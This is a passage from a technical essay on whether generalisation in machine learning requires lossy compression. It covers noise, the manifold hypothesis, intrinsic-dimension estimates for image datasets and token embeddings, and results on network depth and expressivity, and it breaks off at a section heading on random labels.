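# Lossy compression and generalisation: why a model must discard noise to learn the low-dimensional structure of its data

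## What the claim says and the ideas it uses

In machine learning, a model is a rule with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples. A model generalises when it performs well on new data from the same source as its training examples. Many researchers connect this ability with compression, the practice of describing data in fewer bits. An influential, strict version of this idea holds that a model can generalise only by lossy compression, which means keeping the simple structure that its examples share and discarding the rest as noise. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) is a textbook built around compression of roughly this kind, and it presents learning as a search for low-dimensional structure. An image may consist of a million pixel values, yet far fewer numbers may be enough to single it out among the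 images that a camera would ever produce.

### Six readings and a straight line

Suppose a height y depends on a setting x by the rule y = 2x + 1, and the instrument that measures y randomly adds or subtracts 1 at each reading. An observer who does not know the rule takes readings at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets 2, 2, 6, 8, 8 and 10.

Exactly one polynomial of degree five or less passes through all six points, and the observer can recover every reading from its six coefficients. The best-fitting straight line has only a slope and an intercept, both about 1.71. At x = 1 it gives 3.43, but the reading was 2, so the observer cannot recover the readings from it.

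The line still predicts better. At x = 4.5 the true height is 10; the line gives 9.43 and the polynomial 8.40. At x = 6, just outside the recorded range, the true height is 13; the line gives 12 and the polynomial 20. The table compares these two models with two others, one that stores only the average height and one that joins neighbouring points with straight segments. The new readings are at the five midpoints between the old ones.

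| Model | Numbers stored | Average squared error, six old readings | Expected squared error, new readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average height only | 1 | 9.33 | 9.00 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Segments joining neighbours | 6 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Polynomial through every point | 6 | 0 | 2.16 |

The instrument's own error contributes 1 to every figure in the last column, and no model can do anything about that part.

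The third column is the training error, the average error on the examples used to set the model's numbers. The last column is the test error, the average error on examples that played no part in training. *Overfitting*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, defines overfitting as matching, or memorising, the training set so closely that the model fails on new data. The polynomial overfits. The average height underfits, because it discards the upward trend along with the instrument's errors. Theorists often study the gap between test and training error, but a small gap alone does not mean that a model predicts well. The average height has the smallest gap, which is slightly negative, yet it is by far the worst predictor of the four.

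There are two reasons to be careful with this example. First, the straight line did well because the true rule was a straight line. If the process had followed a wavy curve, describing it with the same two numbers would have discarded real structure. Second, the joined segments come quite close to the line, even though they reproduce every faulty reading. Fitting the noise made the predictions worse here, but how much worse depended heavily on what the model did between the points.

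### Lossless and lossy compression

Lossless compression shortens a description by removing redundancy, and the original can be recovered exactly. Zip files and PNG images work this way. Lossy compression also shortens a description, but the original can be recovered only approximately. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a phone photograph that takes up about 25 megabytes as raw pixel values and about 3 megabytes as a JPEG, with no difference a casual viewer would notice.

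The JPEG format drops fine variations of colour because human eyes are bad at seeing them, and MP3 drops frequencies that human ears cannot hear. Both formats are designed for human senses, and Conklin remarks that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably lose the only information in the signal. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes lossy compression more generally as keeping only the information relevant to some goal. Information theorists call the number of bits kept the rate and the error they accept the distortion, and a lower rate generally means a higher distortion.

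The six readings also show that lossless compression can use structure. Someone who knew the true line could record the formula y = 2x + 1 and a single bit for each reading, plus or minus. This description is exact but still separates the pattern from the noise, and predicting a new height requires only the formula. So a learner may have to separate structure from noise without having to discard the noise. Much of the argument over the word "only" in the claim is about this difference.

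### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more. Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits per outcome, weighted by probability. A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its tosses are mostly predictable, and a long record of them can be compressed to a little under half its length. No lossless code can use fewer bits per outcome, on average, than the entropy.

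In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey the formal links between prediction and compression. They state that a model that assigns probability p to an outcome yields a code that uses roughly log(1/p) bits for it, and that any valid code implies a set of probabilities. They also note that a learning algorithm produces something that makes predictions about new data, whereas a compression algorithm produces a shorter version of the old data and a way to recover it.

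Mutual information, written I(X;Z), measures how many bits of information Z gives about X. When the possible outcomes of X can be listed, it equals the entropy H(X) minus the entropy that remains in X once Z is known. Suppose X is the roll of a fair die and Z is whether the roll is odd or even. Knowing Z reduces the possible rolls from six to three, which lowers the entropy of X from 2.58 bits to 1.58 bits, so Z carries one bit about X.

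Now suppose the task is to say whether the roll was even. Z is then a perfect summary, and the 1.58 bits it left out were of no use. Another summary, which records whether the roll was high (4, 5, 6) or low (1, 2, 3), also carries one bit about X, but only about 0.08 bits about whether the roll was even. Both summaries compress the roll by the same amount, but the second is nearly useless for this task. The amount of compression therefore does not show whether a model kept the right information.

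### Four meanings of "noise"

In this subject noise means whatever in the data does not help to predict new cases. At least four different things fit that description.

Measurement error is the most literal kind of noise. The instrument's error of plus or minus 1 moves each reading off the true line, and grain in a camera sensor moves an image off the surface where clean images would lie. A model that recovers the surface removes this noise without losing any information about the thing measured.

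Some variation in the data is real but irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting in a photograph when the job is to name the object. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call this a nuisance, which they define as a random variable n that affects the data x but has zero mutual information with the answer y. They also prove that whenever the possible answers form a discrete list, the data can be written as a fixed function of the answer and some nuisance independent of it. For the die, the answer is odd or even, the nuisance is whether the roll was the lowest, middle or highest number of that group, and the two together determine the roll. Changing the lighting moves an image along the surface of possible photographs, so removing sensor grain leaves the lighting in place. Lighting also stops being noise when the task changes,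 for instance to guessing the time of day, and a model that generates images has to keep it.

A wrong label is an error in the answer given for a training example, such as a photograph of a cat tagged as a dog. The image may have no flaws. A model can match the label only by treating that image, or a small region of similar images around it, as an exception.

The last kind of noise comes from which examples happened to end up in the sample, and it can occur even when every record is correct. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so a learner who sees seven heads and concludes that the coin is biased has learned a property of the sample. In photographs, this noise often appears as a false association, as when most of the cows in a training set happen to stand on grass and a classifier comes to rely on the grass. Collecting more examples from the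 same source shrinks these chance associations, but it does not reduce sensor grain or, if the same careless person goes on labelling, the rate of wrong labels.

### Three things a learner can compress

The word "compression" is just as slippery, because people apply it to different objects.

The data distribution is the source that produces the examples. Compressing it means finding a short description of the kind of data that occurs, such as the formula for a line or a low-dimensional surface that contains nearly all natural images.

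Compression can also apply to the representation of each input. A neural network passes an input, X, through layers of simple computations, and the numbers it computes along the way form a representation, Z. Compression here means that the mutual information I(X;Z) is small, so Z contains little information about X beyond what the task requires.

The third is the set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, distinguish weights from representations. The weights represent the training set, while the network's internal activity represents new inputs. Weights are compressed when a short description of them is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. Achille and Soatto limited the information in the weights of an image classifier and measured how much was required to fit its training data. When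 the photographs had randomly assigned labels, the information required grew in proportion to the number of examples, as one would expect if the network stored each label separately. With the real labels, it levelled off. Goldberg and colleagues describe a related idea, in which the learner keeps a small part of the training sample and rebuilds its whole rule from that part.

A network can be highly compressed in one of these senses and not at all in another. Imagine a network that stores its training images in a lookup table and outputs only the label beside each one. Its representation of a training image is only a single label, but its weights hold the entire training set, and it is useless on new images. A similar objection appears in the literature. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a construction by Hafez-Kolahi and others in which a network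 memorises its training labels yet counts as compressed by the classical measure on representations. Yang and colleagues complain that research on compressing weights and research on compressing representations have developed separately, so it is unclear whether they study one property or "distinct phenomena that share a name".

Compressing a network's weights has some connection to compressing its representations. Yang and colleagues prove that the length of a description of the weights limits how much the part of the network that computes the representation can depend on its particular training data. Achille and colleagues derive a bound on the information in a network's activity from the information in its weights, and they stress that the reverse bound does not hold. A short description of the weights therefore places some limits on the representations, but compact representations guarantee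 nothing about the weights, as the lookup table illustrates.

### Whether discarding noise helps or is necessary

The claim that generalisation comes from lossy compression has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker reading is that models that discard noise tend to predict new data better than models that keep it. The stronger reading is that discarding noise is necessary, so a model that discards nothing cannot generalise. A single sound counterexample would refute the stronger reading but not the weaker one. Both readings are vague until one specifies which noise is discarded and which object is compressed.

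Conklin comes close to the stronger reading when he writes that "a lossless format memorizes" and that a lossy one "is forced to abstract". *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025), an analysis of simple layered networks, also comes close to it, stating that a lossless encoding typically leads to "rote learning", with no generalisation to be expected. Buchanan and colleagues title a section "Necessity of Lossy Coding", but their argument there starts from finite samples and the finite precision of computers, so it is more about coding data than about how trained classifiers behave.

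*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) challenges the widespread belief that image classifiers succeed by progressively discarding irrelevant detail. It describes a network whose input can be reconstructed exactly from any layer before the final step, which reduces everything to a choice among object classes. The network classified photographs about as accurately as a comparable standard network. This is strong evidence that the representations inside a network need not be compressed for it to generalise, although the final step still discards nearly everything about the photograph. It leaves open whether the weights must be compressed.

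A network's expressive power, meaning the functions it can represent for some setting of its weights, is also a separate matter, because a network that can represent the wild polynomial can usually represent the straight line too.

The weaker reading does not always hold for representations either. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) compared representation compression with generalisation in networks whose internal values take only two levels. The relationship varied with the architecture and the dataset, and in some cases networks with more compressed representations generalised worse.

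## The manifold hypothesis and how far real data obey it

A fixed camera photographs a mug on a turntable at every angle. If each photograph has 64 by 64 grey pixels, it is a list of 4,096 numbers, which is a single point in a space with 4,096 axes. The number of axes is the ambient dimension, D. Only the angle of the turntable changes between photographs, so one number is enough to identify any photograph in the set. The intrinsic dimension, d, is how many numbers are needed to do this, so here it is 1. As the turntable rotates, the point moves along a curve through the 4,096-dimensional space and returns to its start after a full turn.

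That curve is a manifold, a shape that may be curved but looks flat up close. A short stretch of it looks like a straight line, just as a small patch of the Earth looks like a plane. If the camera could also move up and down, the photographs would form a two-dimensional surface, and a dimmer on the lamp would add a third dimension.

Because the manifold is curved, a straight line between two points on it can leave it. For example, the midpoint of the line between two photographs of a mug taken a quarter-turn apart is their pixel-by-pixel average. It shows a double exposure with two faint handles, which the camera could never have recorded. A method that can only fit flat planes will therefore need many more than the manifold's d dimensions to cover the data.

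According to the manifold hypothesis, real high-dimensional data such as photographs lie on or near manifolds whose dimension d is far smaller than the dimension D of the data space. If so, a model could describe a photograph by its position on the manifold and discard any small deviation from it.

### Why random pixels almost never make a photograph

If each pixel takes a random grey level from 0 to 255, two pixels differ by 16 levels or less about one time in eight. In an ordinary photograph, well over half of neighbouring pairs are that similar, because most of them belong to the same patch of wall or skin. If the 4,096 pixels are divided into 2,048 neighbouring pairs, the chance that at least half the pairs in a random image are that similar is below one in 10³⁶⁰. Even a random image that passed this test would be far more likely to look like a blur than a mug.

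*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) cites this rarity as one of two common arguments for the hypothesis. The other is that small changes in brightness or contrast turn any image into very similar images.

Neither argument shows that d is small. Rarity does not imply low dimension, because a tiny solid ball in 4,096-dimensional space also takes up a negligible share of the space, yet it has all 4,096 dimensions. The transformations identify some directions in which images vary, but they give only a minimum for d, and the maximum has to be measured.

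### From finding manifolds to testing for them

Two methods published in 2000 made the idea popular. Isomap links each data point to its nearest neighbours, measures the distance between far-apart points by adding up short steps along these links, and draws a low-dimensional map that preserves the distances. Locally linear embedding describes each point as a weighted average of its neighbours and looks for a low-dimensional arrangement in which the same weights still describe each point. Both methods assume a manifold, but Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* that manifold-learning algorithms will fit some smooth structure even to data that did not come from one.

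Every finite dataset lies exactly on some one-dimensional manifold, because a long and winding enough curve can pass through any finite set of points, just as a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any six readings. A test of the manifold hypothesis therefore needs further conditions.

In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013; journal version 2016), Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan rule out the thread by limiting the manifold's volume (its length, if it is one-dimensional) and its reach. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, and a surface that bends sharply or nearly touches itself has a small reach.

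The user of the test chooses an error ε, a dimension d, a maximum volume, a minimum reach and a confidence level. The algorithm draws a number of samples that depends on these choices. It then reports either that some d-dimensional manifold with roughly the permitted volume and reach lies within about ε of the data on average, or that no manifold within those limits does. The finding is correct with the chosen confidence. Because the limits are approximate, both findings can be correct in borderline cases.

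This result shows what is possible in principle, but Robinson and colleagues note that the paper does not give the values of key constants needed to run the test in practice.

### Measuring dimension from distances to neighbours

Most researchers estimate the data's intrinsic dimension, d, directly instead of testing whether the manifold hypothesis holds. The usual methods rely on how quickly the number of points within a given radius of a data point grows as the radius increases. If the points are spread evenly along a curve, doubling the radius doubles the number of points inside. On a surface, it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies the number by 2^d.

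The estimator of Levina and Bickel, from 2004, turns this into a formula. Take a data point x and write T₁, T₂, … Tₖ for the distances to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest, and so on up to the k-th. If the points near x are evenly spread, a neighbour that lies within distance Tₖ also lies within a smaller distance T with probability (T/Tₖ) to the power d. It follows that the natural logarithm of Tₖ/Tⱼ averages 1/d over the neighbours inside Tₖ. So one averages the logarithms and inverts the result:

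d(x) ≈ (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

Suppose the four nearest neighbours of x are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The natural logarithms of the largest distance divided by each of the others are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.29, which add up to 2.37. The estimated dimension is 3 divided by 2.37, or about 1.3. If the distances are instead 9, 9.5, 9.8 and 10, the logarithms add up to 0.177 and the estimate is about 17. In high dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its outer edge, so the neighbours are all about equally far away.

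An estimate from a single point is very rough, so researchers combine the logarithms from thousands of points before inverting the result. TwoNN, a popular variant, uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point.

These methods have trouble in high dimensions. Halving the typical distance between neighbours in d dimensions takes 2 to the power d times as many data points, or about a million times as many for d = 20. Neighbours in high-dimensional data are therefore never very close, and the neighbourhood of a point takes in a good part of the dataset. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran both estimators on manifolds of known dimension and found that they underestimated the dimension, by a margin that grew drastically as the true dimension increased.

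### What the measurements give

Pope and colleagues applied the Levina–Bickel estimator to standard image collections, using between 3 and 20 neighbours. The table compares their estimates with those in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026), which cover two classes from each collection, such as the digit 3 or photographs of koalas. Huang and colleagues compared four versions of a method that uses both distances and angles between neighbours, and corrects for underestimation by matching the data against simulated samples of known dimension. Their range covers the results from these four versions and from TwoNN.

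| Image collection | Numbers per image | Pope and colleagues, whole collection | Huang and colleagues, single classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 | 12–20 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 13–26 | 16–34 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 | 21–59 |

Pope and colleagues tested their estimator on realistic images whose dimension they could control. They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 input numbers into a picture, to generate 10,000 pictures of one dog breed while holding all but a chosen number of the inputs at zero. The pictures cannot have more dimensions than there are free inputs. With 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 free inputs, the estimates from 20 neighbours were 2.2, 5.5, 11.8, 19.0 and 27.9, so they were somewhat too high for 16 or fewer inputs. With 64 and 128 free inputs, the estimates were 31.9 and 31.3.

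I would not read that plateau as a success, because 10,000 pictures may be too few to reveal more than about 30 dimensions, or the extra inputs may have hardly changed the pictures. An estimate near 30 does not rule out a much larger number of dimensions.

In another experiment, Pope and colleagues added random noise in 256 directions to the CIFAR-10 images, which guarantees a dimension of at least 256. With 3 to 5 neighbours, the estimate rose only from 13–21 to 20–28. With noise in 2,560 directions, it reached 136–197. They attribute the low estimates to a shortage of samples, and add that the natural differences between images may still dominate the noise. So the method responds to extra dimensions, but it can miss a couple of hundred of them if the data vary little along them.

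Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) propose an estimator that recovers the dimension of spheres when it is between 10 and 40, a range where TwoNN and Levina–Bickel give values that are too low. It also gives higher values than TwoNN on MNIST. As an independent check, they trained networks to squeeze each digit image through a narrow layer and rebuild it. The rebuilding error was about 21% higher when the layer's width matched TwoNN's estimate than when it matched their own, and widening the layer beyond their estimate brought no improvement. They tried widths from 13 to 31, so the result supports a dimension in the low tens for MNIST digits.

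Other estimates differ widely. Huang and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 66 to 152 for single MNIST digits, from methods based on diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from images. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face. Only two camera angles and the lighting vary, so the dimension should be 3. The estimates run from 3.5 to 25.7, and for the digit 1 in MNIST they run from 7.9 to 84.7. In both cases one method gives the highest estimate, and the other seven stay below 16.

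Preprocessing can matter as much as the choice of method. When Huang and colleagues gave every koala photograph the same average brightness and contrast, two of their dimension estimates rose, one from 24.9 to 72.2 and the other from 45.0 to 70.0. This removes variation, so the true dimension cannot have gone up.

The figures therefore support only a rough estimate. At the distances between neighbouring images in these collections, images vary in tens of ways, or perhaps a hundred or two, out of the hundreds or thousands that their pixels would allow.

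### Several manifolds instead of one

A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, and there is little reason to expect that of real images. A handwritten 1 has a slant and a length, whereas an 8 has two loops that can vary separately. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions.

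Levina–Bickel estimates of intrinsic dimension, computed separately for each class in six image collections, differed widely between classes in every collection except SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. To test whether the differences were an accident of sampling, the estimates were repeated on random subsets of 1,000 images per class (300 for CIFAR-100, which has few images per class). They varied much less between subsets of one class than between classes, again except in SVHN.

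Brown and colleagues also tested whether the data form separate pieces by training image generators. A generator that turns random numbers into images by a continuous function cannot produce two disconnected pieces, because its outputs must also fill the gap between them. They compared one generator trained on a whole collection with a set of generators, one per class, that used the same total amount of computation. They measured how far the generated images differed from real ones by FID, where lower is better. The separate generators improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images at random made both scores worse, so the gain did not come merely from having more generators.

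The evidence is weaker on other datasets. On SVHN, the random split did slightly better than the split by class. On CIFAR-100, the separate generators did much worse than a single one, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few images in each class. They also acknowledge that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may overlap, and that dimension may vary within a single connected piece.

All of this is consistent with the data being low-dimensional, but it slightly changes the description of an image. The description must first state which manifold the image is on and then give its position there. The number of coordinates depends on the manifold.

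### Token embeddings

Robinson and colleagues' objection goes further and concerns language models. A language model first divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which is learned in training. Many analyses assume that the embeddings lie on a smooth manifold of low curvature.

For each token, Robinson and colleagues counted the other tokens within a given radius and plotted the count against the radius on logarithmic scales. On a manifold, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token when the slope changed significantly, at the 0.001 level. They also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall but not rise as the radius grows.

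| Model | Tokens | Tokens where the manifold hypothesis fails | Numbers per embedding | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 768 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 4,096 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 4,096 | 108 | 5 |

Rejections of the looser structure were rarer still, with 19 in GPT2, three in Mistral7B, one in Llemma7B and none in Pythia6.9B.

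The failures come to about one token in a thousand, roughly as many as a test at the 0.001 level would produce by chance if nobody corrected for the number of tokens tested. Robinson and colleagues state that their reported p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest, between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, are far too small to be chance results of that kind. So some of the irregularities are probably real, but the counts alone are weak evidence of how common they are.

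Robinson and colleagues also acknowledge that a rejection may mean the manifold is sharply curved rather than absent, because their test needs an estimate of the reach, which they judged by inspecting plots. The embeddings are also learned by a model, so an irregularity in them does not directly show an irregularity in language. The result is weak evidence about raw data such as photographs. It matters more for theories that assume a model's inputs are smooth.

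Schulte and Rügamer make a simpler objection. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its embeddings are a finite set of separate points, and the exact dimension of that set is zero. Dimension is usually defined by how fast a neighbourhood fills up as its radius grows, in the limit as the radius goes to zero. Below a certain radius each token is alone in its neighbourhood, so the rate is zero. They use the same definition to argue that estimates of the dimension of a network's hidden layers cannot be tracking the true values.

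### Manifolds whose shape is known

With real data nobody knows the true dimension, curvature or reach, so it is hard to tell whether a strange result comes from the data or from the estimator. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) extended two older image collections to try to build sets in which these quantities are known. dSprites shows a square, an ellipse or a heart that varies in size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position, so d is 4. COIL-20 shows 20 objects that can turn, change in size and rotate within the picture, so d is 3. Every image in both has 4,096 pixels.

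Koulakis and Seibold rendered the images on a dense grid of settings, so they could compute volume, curvature and reach from the differences between neighbouring images. They then fitted manifolds to samples of increasing size and compared the errors with two theoretical bounds. The error shrank at close to the rate given by a 2018 bound by Fefferman and others, and more slowly than the rate given by a bound based on dimension alone. They had expected this because their fitting method used only flat pieces. They had to choose the constants in both bounds to fit the observed curves, so the comparison tests how fast the error shrinks, not how large it is.

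The method works only up to four or five dimensions, well below any estimate for natural photographs. Jagged edges also distort its measurements when the steps between settings become very fine and the pixel grid stays the same. The image of a heart that moves by a hundredth of a pixel does not change smoothly unless the software blends the edges carefully. So even a noiseless, artificial image set with exactly four degrees of freedom can stop looking like a smooth manifold at a fine enough scale.

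### Dimension depends on scale

Camera noise has the same effect and is much harder to avoid. In the mug example, if the sensor shifts each pixel by about 2 grey levels at random, two photographs taken at the same angle will be about 180 units apart in the 4,096-dimensional space, because many small differences add up. Neighbourhoods smaller than about 180 units will then contain a cloud that spreads in every direction and has dimension 4,096. If turning the table by one degree moves the photograph by about 320 units, the cloud looks thin at a scale of several hundred units and the loop appears, with dimension 1. At a scale larger than the whole loop, the photographs merge into a single blob with dimension 0.

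Ong and colleagues tested how noise affects dimension estimates by sampling 2,500 points from a six-dimensional sphere in 11-dimensional space and adding noise in all 11 directions. TwoNN gave 5.85 without noise, 8.58 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and 10.23 with 0.1. The Levina–Bickel estimate barely changed at the lower noise level, at 5.92, but rose to 8.04 at the higher one. They describe estimating the dimension of noisy data as partly an ill-defined problem, because the noisy points occupy all the dimensions of the surrounding space.

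Huang and colleagues found that dimension estimators that rely on more distant neighbours are less sensitive to noise, since noise disturbs the smallest distances first. The drawback is that a larger neighbourhood also includes more of the manifold's curvature. The dimension estimates for the embeddings in the table above also depend on scale. For the same GPT2 tokens, the median dimension is 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones.

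The exact dimension, in the limit of zero radius, is therefore of little use here, because it is D for data with noise in every pixel and zero for a list of tokens. The manifold hypothesis makes sense only at a stated resolution. In the test of Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, for example, the user has to supply ε along with d. With ε at 150 units, a one-dimensional loop of modest length comes close enough to every noisy photograph of the mug. With ε at 50, no such loop does. Someone studying the sensor's grain would have to work at that finer resolution, where the photographs fill all 4,096 dimensions.

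## Whether a network can represent a function and whether it can learn it

Even if the data lie near a low-dimensional manifold at some useful resolution, a network must still be able to compute the right function on that manifold, and training must find that function from a limited number of examples. Meeting the first requirement does not guarantee the second, because some functions are easy for a network to compute but close to impossible for it to learn.

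### Where the error comes from

Theorists divide the error of a trained model into parts. They start with a family of rules, such as all straight lines, or all the functions that one network can compute for some setting of its weights. The approximation error is how much worse the best rule in the family does on new data than the best rule of any kind. The estimation error is the extra error from having to choose a rule using a finite sample. The optimisation error is the extra error that arises when training misses the rule that fits the sample best. Together they give

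test error = unavoidable noise + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Applied to the six readings from the first section, with errors averaged over the five midpoints, this gives:

| Family of rules | Unavoidable noise | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Straight lines | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| Polynomials up to degree five | 1 | 0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

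The optimisation error is zero in every row, because a formula gives the best fit in each family. The estimation error for constants is zero only by luck, because the six readings average exactly 6, which is also the average true height at the midpoints.

Networks have no such formula. Their optimisation error can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes produces a rule that does better on new data than the rule that best fits the sample.

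Results about expressive power concern only the approximation error. The polynomials here are more expressive than the straight lines, but they predict worse because their estimation error is larger. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on learning theory, uses the same three-way division but warns that the parts are hard to separate in practice, because the assumptions that make a function easy to approximate also tend to help generalisation.

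### What universal approximation leaves out

A network with one hidden layer computes a sum of m terms:

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

Each term is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function σ. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that, for any continuous function on a bounded region such as a cube and any tolerance ε above zero, some network of this form stays within ε of the function throughout the region. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, trace the result to Cybenko, who proved it in 1989 for activation functions that go from 0 to 1. In 1993 Leshno and others showed that every continuous activation function works unless it is a polynomial. Polynomials fail because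 adding neurons doesn't raise the degree of the sum. For example, a sum of cubic polynomials has degree at most three.

In one dimension the proof can be simple. Suppose a function never changes faster than 3 units per unit of x, and the tolerance is 0.1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 30 equal steps. At the start of each step, one neuron with a step-shaped activation moves the network's output to the function's value there. The function changes by at most 3/30 = 0.1 within a step, so the output stays within the tolerance.

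This staircase is a lookup table with 30 entries, so the theorem does little to explain what makes networks special. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, as Weierstrass proved in 1885. The universal approximation theorem doesn't specify how many neurons are needed, how to find the weights, how the network behaves outside the region, or how many examples a learner needs.

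The number of neurons can grow exponentially with the input dimension. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction that cuts a D-dimensional cube into cells of side δ and uses about (1/δ)^D neurons. Barron showed in 1993 that, for functions that do not oscillate too strongly, a network with about m neurons can achieve an average squared error of at most 4r²B²/m, where r is the radius of the region and B measures the oscillation. The dimension does not appear in this formula, but *Approximation is expensive* points out that B itself grows exponentially with the input dimension.

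### What depth adds

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, built functions that deep networks compute cheaply and shallow ones cannot. His building block is a tent. It rises in a straight line from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = ½, and falls back to 0 at z = 1. Three ReLU neurons are enough to compute it:

T(z) = σ(2σ(z) − 4σ(z − ½))

Feeding the output of one tent into another gives a graph with two peaks. As z goes from 0 to ½, the first tent's output goes from 0 to 1, which takes the second tent through a complete rise and fall. As z goes from ½ to 1, the first tent's output goes back to 0, and the second tent rises and falls again. Each further tent doubles the number of peaks, so k tents give 2^(k−1).

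Ten tents use 30 neurons and produce 512 peaks. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons to produce the same sawtooth, because each ReLU neuron can add only one bend to the graph and the sawtooth has 1,023 bends between 0 and 1. Twenty tents use 60 neurons, while a network with one hidden layer would need more than a million.

Telgarsky's general theorem shows that for every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that smaller, shallower networks cannot approximate. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k neurons differs from it by at least 1/64, averaged over the unit cube. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 neurons, and a 20-layer network needs more than a million to bring the average difference below 1/64.

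The proof counts how often a function can cross the level ½. A function computed by a ReLU network with m neurons in l layers can cross it at most 2(2m/l)^l times. Because the number of layers is in the exponent and the number of neurons is only in the base, adding layers raises this limit much faster than adding neurons.

These functions are extreme, however, and the one for k = 20 has 2^8003 peaks between 0 and 1, far more than ordinary computer arithmetic can distinguish. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), by Eldan and Shamir, gives a less extreme example in high dimensions. The steepness of its functions grows only moderately with the dimension, but a two-layer network needs exponentially more width than a three-layer network to approximate them well.

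The advantage also depends on how one measures the size of a network. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures it by a particular norm of the weights, and shows that the size needed to represent the sawtooth then grows exponentially with the number of tents at any depth. By that measure, depth brings little or no benefit here, because the deep network needs large weights to use fewer neurons.

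Training usually does not find such functions either. *Approximation is expensive* cites work showing that in practice networks do not learn some of the fractal-like functions they could compute. It also cites a finding that the graphs of ReLU networks typically have far fewer straight pieces than the networks' size allows.

### Curved manifolds and flat boundaries

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied typical deep networks instead of special functions. They followed a circle of inputs from layer to layer through untrained networks with random weights.

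With small weights, the circle shrinks towards a point. With larger weights, each layer multiplies the squared distance between neighbouring points by a factor χ greater than 1. If χ is 2, ten layers stretch a short piece of the circle about 32-fold. Enlarging a circle would on its own make it flatter, but the bend in every neuron's activation function keeps adding curvature, so the total turning along the curve grows exponentially with depth.

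Width helps much less than depth. For a common S-shaped activation function, Poole and colleagues prove that one hidden layer of N neurons can stretch the circle to a length of at most 2√N, where length is normalised for the number of neurons. Using 100 times as many neurons therefore raises this limit only tenfold.

A classifier usually separates its classes with a flat boundary in the last layer. Poole and colleagues traced a flat boundary back to the input and found that, in some directions, its curvature grew exponentially with the number of layers. So a deep network can move two intertwined manifolds to opposite sides of a flat boundary, which researchers call disentangling or flattening them.

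This result concerns capacity. The networks were untrained, and their forward pass made a simple circle more tangled, so the result does not show that trained networks flatten the manifolds on which real data lie.

### Networks that fit random labels

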